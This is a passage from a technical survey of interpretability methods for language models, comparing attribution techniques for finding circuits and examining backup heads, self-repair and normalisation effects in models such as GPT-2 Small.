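Exact patching probably did worse because it changes one component at a time while the others keep their original activations, whereas the benchmark replaces almost all of them at once. A component with a duplicate looks useless when only it is changed, but may be essential when its duplicate is replaced too. Leave-one-out fell behind LRP on long film reviews in much the same way. The opposite procedure, restoring one component at a time, did even worse, with an average CPR of about 0.28. This is probably because most components in these tasks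 have no effect unless others are working.

### Learning the ranking directly

Matryoshka Attribution avoids one-at-a-time tests by training the scores. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method picks a random budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then mixes each component's own activation with its activation from the second prompt:

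mixed activation = weight × own activation + (1 − weight) × activation from second prompt

Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original preference. The budget changes from step to step, so the method learns one ranking that has to work for both small and large circuits.

With plain gradient descent, the first training step gives, on average, the scores from a version of Integrated Gradients that puts most weight on the middle of the path, minus their average. Stopping the method there gives a CPR of 1.33, about the same as ordinary Integrated Gradients. Further training raises the CPR to 2.06 because it updates each score while other components are already partly switched off.

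A version that scores connections instead of components led the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. On indirect objects in GPT-2, this version reached 10.59 in validation tests. CPR has no upper limit, and a score far above 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer a much larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, because it leaves out components that promote the wrong answer. Such a circuit exaggerates the behaviour, so it is more useful for finding the parts that promote an answer than for explaining what the whole model does. On compactness, the same version averaged 0.83, below the 0.93 for attribution patching with Integrated Gradients.

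Training also hides redundancy, just as searching for the smallest sufficient set of inputs does. If either of two heads can perform the same function, one can rank near the top and the other near the bottom, even if both were active.

### Credit for controlling attention

The two versions of RelP differ only in whether they credit a component for changing what an attention head attends to. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, holding the attention weights constant gave a CPR of 0.25, while passing credit through them by the ordinary gradient gave 1.41. The difference arises because, in the known circuit for this task, some heads detect the repeated name and change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend to the other name. Holding the weights constant gives the earlier heads no credit for this. On Llama-3.1-8B the order reversed, with 1.11 for constant weights and 0.41 for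 the ordinary gradient, so using the ordinary gradient is not a general solution.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LTP, that lets the user set how much credit goes to control (the queries and keys in attention heads, and the gates in gated neurons). LTP starts with the direction in the residual stream that raises the chosen token's logit and passes it backward through the model. At an attention head, half of it normally follows the values, a quarter follows the queries and a quarter follows the keys. At a gated neuron, half follows the gate. A component's score is the overlap between what it writes to the residual stream and the direction that arrives there. The method needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, and no second prompt.

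Jantsch and colleagues varied how credit was split between content and the queries, keys and gates. Scores for input tokens were best with 50 to 70 per cent of the credit on content, while scores for heads and neurons were best with only about 20 per cent. Both findings come from a set of factual prompts. The low share for heads and neurons fits the GPT-2 result, since many components matter for how they direct other components.

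One test compared LTP with exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. A few strong heads can therefore produce a high ordinary correlation. On long passages, LTP took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

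LTP's results on removal tests were mixed. Jantsch and colleagues set components to zero in order of their scores, then kept only the top-scoring ones in a second test, and combined the two results. On factual prompts, LTP scored 123.5, compared with 92.8 for ranking attention heads by how active they were and 81.4 for attribution patching. On indirect objects, the activity ranking did best with 92.9, followed by LTP with 86.9 and attribution patching with 84.4. The comparison did not include RelP or AttnLRP. Setting activations to zero can also push a model into states it never normally enters.

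### Neurons and learned features

Many researchers prefer learned features to neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Jafari and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M seem to support this preference. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Jafari and colleagues also removed the circuit and tested the rest of the model, which can expose parts the circuit missed. Removing a few features badly damaged performance, but similar damage required removing hundreds of neurons. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

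*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which used the attribution rule RelP, concludes instead that a small share of the neurons can account for a behaviour, without a trained dictionary of features. According to Arora and colleagues, that work showed that RelP was effective at finding neurons with a causal effect on a variety of tasks, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adopted its version of the rules. The size of a neuron circuit depends partly on the rule, because a poor rule ranks many unneeded neurons above the necessary ones.

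For single neurons, the choice between gradients and LRP seems to matter less than for whole layers. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, AttnLRP had an average CPR of 1.63 and attribution patching 1.49, a much smaller gap than between 1.32 and 0.46 for larger components. Changing one neuron is a small change, which a straight-line approximation handles well. Arora and colleagues found that the methods' results differed mainly for feed-forward layers and hardly at all for attention heads, which matches Jafari and colleagues' correlations. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 6.22 on the neuron tasks, so both approximations could improve a lot by this measure.

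### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), show how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers first train a second network whose features imitate the model's feed-forward layers. For the chosen prompt, they substitute these features for the layers, hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the direct effect of one on another is exact within the substitute model:

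direct effect of s on t = activation of s × total weight of the linear routes from s to t

To measure influence along longer paths, the method takes the absolute value of each effect and scales the effects arriving at each feature so that they add up to 1. It multiplies these shares along each path, then adds the products for all paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

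Suppose an output receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, and Q receives equal amounts from P and R. Ignoring signs, the output's shares are ¾ for P and ¼ for Q, and Q's shares are ½ each for P and R. P's total influence is ¾ + ¼ × ½ = ⅞, and R's is ⅛. P lowers the output by activating Q, yet that path adds to P's influence. The total is useful for deciding which features to keep in a readable diagram, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing P.

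Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to those positions, which is an important step in the indirect-object task. Paths also end at the correction terms, which are themselves unexplained. The graph contains only active features, so it omits features that others suppressed or that would have taken over after a failure.

### Credit that builds up along paths

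In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace paths without training a second network. Their method, UNPACK, starts with what each component adds directly to the chosen logit, then repeatedly divides that credit among earlier components until it reaches the input tokens. At each attention head, credit can follow the keys, the queries and the values. On GPT-2 Small, one version that followed only the keys ranked the indirect object first on 21 per cent of prompts. Following all three raised this to 97 per cent.

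UNPACK can also assign different credit to two copies of the same word. When Chen and colleagues explained the logit for the repeated name, its first mention received 22 per cent of the positive credit and its second received 7 per cent. In similar prompts without a repeated name, the word in the second position received 24 per cent of the credit for its own logit. The difference reflects the two mentions' roles, because the second triggers the suppression of the name.

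Dividing credit by a sum whose terms nearly cancel can make scores extremely large, as happens in basic LRP. UNPACK limits growth to a factor of 1.25 per step by keeping the denominator at or above 80 per cent of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. In a check on ten prompts without any such limit, the indirect object outranked the second mention of the other name only half the time.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit leaves another problem unsolved. UNPACK ranks components by the total absolute credit of their paths, which favors early attention heads and feed-forward layers because they lie on a huge number of paths. Suppose an early layer lies on ten paths worth +1 and ten worth −1, while a later head lies on one path worth 5. The early layer gets a total of 20 and ranks first, although its contributions sum to zero. Restricting the search to one kind of connection,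 such as queries, brought the expected heads back to the top, but the researcher has to know which kind to look for.

They describe this weakness but did not measure it. In five Pythia models, they removed a component's contribution from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later feed-forward layers, and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The scores tracked the damage well. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers. However, those scores measure a single step from one component to the next, and the experiments did not test the totals that build up over many steps.

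## Backup components and self-repair in language models

Tests that change one component at a time undervalue any component whose work another can do. In language models, later components often respond to the failure of an earlier one by partly compensating for it, which researchers call self-repair. Most of what they know about it comes from one simple task in one model, GPT-2 Small, where they have identified both the attention heads that normally supply the answer and the heads that can replace them.

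### The indirect object task

In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Performance is the logit for "Mary" (the indirect object) minus the logit for "John" (the subject).

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a map of the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. After earlier heads have detected the repeated name, three name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Two negative name-mover heads make that name less likely. Callum McDougall and colleagues later showed that one of these, head 7 in layer 10, suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict.

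Wang and colleagues also switched off the name movers and looked for heads that began to contribute more. They found eight, which they called backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the backups work. Setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. That small loss makes the heads that supply the answer look as if they barely matter. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the margin, which is what its outputs add without passing through later components.

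| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11. The other heads' contribution rose by slightly more, 1.17, because as a group they switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. The documented backups therefore account for only about half of the total increase. They are still important, because removing them along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

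### The Hydra effect and the search for a mechanism

Later in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model, and named it the Hydra effect. They replaced a layer's output with its output on another prompt from the same task, then measured how much later layers contributed directly to the answer's logit. The later layers made up for part of the lost contribution. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the model's leading answer.

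Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads, replacing their outputs with ones drawn from general text rather than from one task. They traced part of the repair to layer normalisation and part to small groups of late neurons that counteract a head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

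These studies all measured direct contributions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this measure becomes less reliable further from the output, which may be why every compensating component found this way is in a late layer.

### Effects that cancel

Self-repair also makes attribution patching less accurate. This method uses a gradient to quickly estimate the effect of changing a component. Such estimates are useful in large models, which have too many components to test individually. For example, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

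Saturated attention is one source of error in attribution patching. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first has an attention score 5 higher than the second. The first token gets 99.3 per cent of the attention. If patching a key turns this lead into a deficit of 5, its share falls to 0.7 per cent. Attribution patching predicts a share of 92.7 per cent, because it extrapolates from the shallow slope at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

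The other reason is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly while also causing later components to lower it. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose all of the indirect effect in a 12-layer model passes through one layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The estimates add up to 11, and the method divides by 11 instead of 12 because the component's own layer contributes nothing, so the result is 1. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence,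 but the method no longer misses the component.

On Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction. GradDrop helped in particular with three feed-forward components that had been badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

The combined method, AtP*, still estimates the effect of changing one component. If a backup fully compensates for that component, changing it has no effect, so even a perfect estimate would be zero. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-ranked components exactly, then patching random subsets of the rest together to put a limit on what the ranking missed. This check could expose some hidden groups.

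### Attention that shifts to a copy

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate joint effects and found a kind of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of ½, ½ and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other of the two, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

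The gradient has the same blind spot. If pⱼ is the attention weight of token j and gⱼ is the output's slope with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the token's attention score is

slope for score j = pⱼ × Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When the tokens that get most of the attention carry the same information, their values of g are equal and those terms vanish, leaving only tokens with tiny weights in the sum. The queries and keys that directed the head's attention then get almost no credit, even if the output depends on the head attending to one of the high-attention tokens.

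The correction leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, usually 2, for the backward pass. This makes the weights more even. If two tokens have equal scores and a third scores 4 lower, the third token's weight rises from 0.9 to 6.3 per cent. The comparison with the third token, which carries different information, then contributes noticeably to the sum, and the slope more than triples.

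Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined. It occurred on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They counted cases where the tokens with more than 1 per cent of the attention had nearly equal values of g. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

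The full method, GIM, also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves the credit passed to each side of a product. Both rules come from LRP methods for transformers. On the circuit benchmark MIB, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. Exact patching scored slightly higher than GIM on the indirect object task in GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24). On the benchmark's other measure, CMD, GIM was about level with the Integrated Gradients version.

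The attention correction may account for little of this. Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn and tested the resulting scores for input tokens. On yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, comprehensiveness was 0.69 for the full method and 0.68 without the attention correction, but 0.36 without the constant normalisation and 0.45 without the halving. The pattern was similar for most other models and datasets. Edin and colleagues also accept that researchers don't always want a joint effect, since some changes to a model would affect only one of the redundant scores.

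### Circuits as logic gates

An attention head that needs only one of two tokens behaves like an OR gate in electronics. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes whole circuits as combinations of three gates. A component needs all of its inputs at an AND gate and any one of them at an OR gate, while at an ADDER gate each input adds its own share.

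Which gates a search can find depends on the direction of patching. Noising starts from the normal prompt and damages one connection at a time. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores one connection at a time. For two inputs that are each worth 1, the changes in output are:

| Gate | Damaging one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 |

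Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. A method that removes connections one after another will discard the first branch of an OR gate and keep the second, because the second is essential once the first is gone. The order of the search can affect which branch survives, which helps explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Gradient-based methods, such as attribution patching, test every connection against the intact model, so they can miss both branches.

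Chen and colleagues use the gates to distinguish two goals that researchers often conflate: finding the smallest circuit that can do the task alone, and finding the smallest circuit whose removal breaks the task. Both circuits need every connection of the ADDER gates. The first also needs every connection of the AND gates but only one from each OR gate, while the second needs every connection of the OR gates but only one from each AND gate. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly and still omit OR-gate connections that help sustain that behaviour.

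Chen and colleagues propose running both the noising and denoising searches and comparing the results. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDER gates. In experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were both necessary. If one search keeps more connections than the other, the method misclassifies some ADDER gates, so Chen and colleagues added a score to detect this.

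### Finding backups by removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues start with the narrower question of which other components become important once researchers remove a set they already know about.

They first prove that some backups are impossible to find by examining each component separately in the intact model. The construction is short. Let p be the signal from a main component, b a backup and n an irrelevant component, all equal to 1 in the intact model, and let

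output = p + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model's output is p + (1 − p)b, where p is a primary component and b is its backup. A third component, n, has no effect on the output. When all three are 1, the output is 1, and setting either b or n to 0 leaves it unchanged. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − p, which is 0, the same as the gradient with respect to n. Any score calculated only from a component's activation, gradient and individual removal effect must therefore be the same for b and n. But if p is first set to 0, the output equals b, so removing b lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

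Removing p alone has no effect either, so in this example the main component and the backup completely hide each other. The formula is an OR gate, so denoising would reveal b. Gong and colleagues instead remove only the chosen set and leave the rest of the model running normally.

Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main set:

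score = size of the candidate's effect with the main set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the model's prediction unchanged. The subtraction matters because a head that is important in both conditions isn't a backup. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small, the method needs 283 forward passes besides the one on the intact model, and no gradients.

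Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect when the main set is removed always equals the sum of the interactions, of every size, that link the candidate to the main set. The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the two separate effects. For Ana and Ben at the door, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The interaction among a larger group is the part of their combined effect that smaller groups leave unexplained. Suppose a third person, Cara, is also holding the door and any one of them is enough. Removing any two has no effect, so every interaction between pairs is zero, and a search limited to pairs would give Cara no credit. The whole effect of removing all three is a three-way interaction. If Ana and Ben are the main set, this interaction accounts for the rise in Cara's effect from 0 to 1 when they leave.

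In GPT-2 Small, a version of the score that includes only pairwise interactions did almost as well as the full version, but took twice as many passes.

### How well the method finds backups

The main test was whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

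| Measure of each head | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Every measure does poorly on the intact model and well when it compares the two states, so the comparison matters much more than the choice of measure. Even with an area of 0.941, the list is imperfect, since only four of the top eight heads and six of the top 20 were documented backups.

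The comparison with 0.665 also slightly overstates CoAx's advantage, because CoAx uses information about which heads are the name movers and the scores in the first column don't. Another method uses that information without removing anything. It checks which heads' outputs grow and shrink along with those of the name movers, and it reached 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only facts about each component separately, but it shows that the intact model contains plenty of information about where the backups are.

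A test that removes the name movers also has a built-in advantage, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. CoAx scored 0.983 on the five heads in this list, while removing each head from the intact model scored 0.444. They also tried removing other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. The documented backups then ranked below average, with an area of about 0.40, so CoAx's earlier result depended on removing the name movers in particular.

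One experiment tested whether the chosen heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers and holding eight other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond. Holding CoAx's top eight reduced the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But a large reduction doesn't prove that the heads were well chosen, since holding GradDrop's top eight reduced the margin by 1.36 even though they included none of the documented backups.

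The last test on this circuit measured completeness. If the circuit is complete, removing the name movers should reduce its margin as much as it reduces the full model's. Gong and colleagues define incompleteness as the gap between these two losses. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed lowered it further, to 0.18. But removing those heads changed the model's predictions differently from removing the documented backups, while the effect of removing CoAx's choices was much more similar. Because incompleteness is a single number, a set of heads can lower it without doing the same job as the documented backups.

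The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. CoAx scores had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four types of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, on a sequence-repeating task, adding the heads selected using CoAx to a circuit worked better than adding random heads every time, and better than adding the next most obvious heads for that task in five of the eight.

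### Repair as a standing counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly an illusion created by deletion. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the signal before the deletion. Removing the signal reduces their counteracting effect in proportion, which looks like repair.

They tested this on statements that a model had to judge true or false, pairing each true statement with a false version that differed only in the stated fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They called these neurons the core and varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it.

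Deleting a neuron can have opposite effects on the true and false halves of a dataset. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of 3, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1. Deleting the neuron sets it to 0, a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond removing the signal and pushes the activation below its value for the false statement. When the model reads the false statement, deletion moves the neuron from 1 to 0, further from its value for the true statement, which strengthens the signal to a dose of +1.5.

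At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of components downstream, which they call directions. A direction is a single neuron, or a similar unit in the weights, that always adds the same vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. Its contribution is the fall in the verdict's margin when it takes the value it has on the paired statement. Ahmad and colleagues found that this contribution follows a straight line:

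contribution = own part + slope × dose

A counterweight is a direction with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope. For one Mistral neuron, the own part on true statements and the slope are both −0.40. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.80 when the signal is intact and by 0.40 at a dose of 0, and it has almost no effect at a dose of −1. A researcher who saw only the effects with the signal intact and at a dose of 0 might conclude that the neuron had repaired half of the damage.

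Of the 81 directions the researchers tested downstream of the core, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The researchers chose the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong", so they were not a random sample. A direction counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which does not show that its response is a straight line. Straight lines predicted the results at two held-out doses, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted them better, as did joining the neighbouring points. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off. The experiments show a smooth, roughly proportional response over the normal range of activations, which rules out a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold.

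The researchers then applied the method to the indirect object task, varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads from the published circuit that lie in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, the negative name mover that suppresses the predicted token, had the steepest slope. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next.

The other negative name mover did not fit the rule at first, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. It was responding mainly through head 7, and its response became a straight line when the researchers varied head 7 along with the name movers. The slopes of the remaining heads changed by at most about a quarter, so the backups were not simply reacting to head 7.

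### Recruitment or release

The two accounts can describe the same component, even though one describes dormant backups that become active and the other describes opposition that was there all along. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, for example, the backup contributes (1 − p) × b. When b is 1, this is a straight line in p with a slope of −1, so the backup meets the dose study's definition of a counterweight. It is also dormant when p is 1, because its contribution is then zero. The connection between p and b exists in the intact model, but it is an interaction, so measuring b alone cannot reveal it.

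Gong and colleagues' own data fit a proportional response better than a switch. As they reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' outputs rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times the original.

A negative slope shows only that a component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, not that the component was opposing the answer. The neurons in the true-or-false task mostly lowered the margin in the intact model, as head 7 does in GPT-2 Small. But the documented backups together raised it by 0.57 even before anyone removed the name movers, so "release of opposition" describes them poorly, though it fits the negative name movers well.

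Both processes probably occur when the name movers are removed. The negative name movers are among the 133 heads whose contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39, and Ahmad and colleagues' results make head 7 the most likely source of much of that rise. CoAx would tend to miss this part of the repair because it is designed to find heads whose effect grows, and the effect of a head that stops opposing the answer shrinks.

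The studies do conflict over particular heads. Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup is head 6 in layer 10, whose direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. In the dose study, the same head is one of the three that did not follow the law, with a slope too close to zero to measure. Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers and recorded the head's direct contribution, whereas the dose study exchanged the signals of two name movers and recorded the head's total effect. The dose study's result also depends on its choice of reference values, since all ten heads followed the law under another choice. Applying both measures to the same intervention could resolve the conflict.

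### How much normalisation explains

Layer normalisation can cause self-repair even when no component changes what it does. If removing a head makes the residual stream 10 per cent smaller, layer normalisation scales up everything that remains by about 11 per cent.

Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by removing heads while holding the normalisation scaling factor at its original value. The documented backup heads kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effects, so normalisation accounted for roughly a fifth. Holding the factor constant also made the backups easier to find, raising the area under the curve from 0.941 to 0.983, because it reduced the growth in unrelated heads' effects by more.

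Ahmad and colleagues put the share much lower. They studied one strong counterweight neuron in each of three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and calculated that normalisation could have caused at most 4.5 per cent of the change in its contribution. In half of the cases, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction. All three neurons' contributions also went from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause.

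These figures measure different things in different models, and the dose study did not repeat the check on GPT-2 Small. Some of the gap probably also comes from the kind of intervention. Setting three heads to zero removes their whole output from the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matching statement may hardly change the stream's size. Rushing and Nanda's finding that normalisation explains part of self-repair therefore holds for deleted heads in GPT-2 Small but doesn't apply to the neurons in the true-or-false task.
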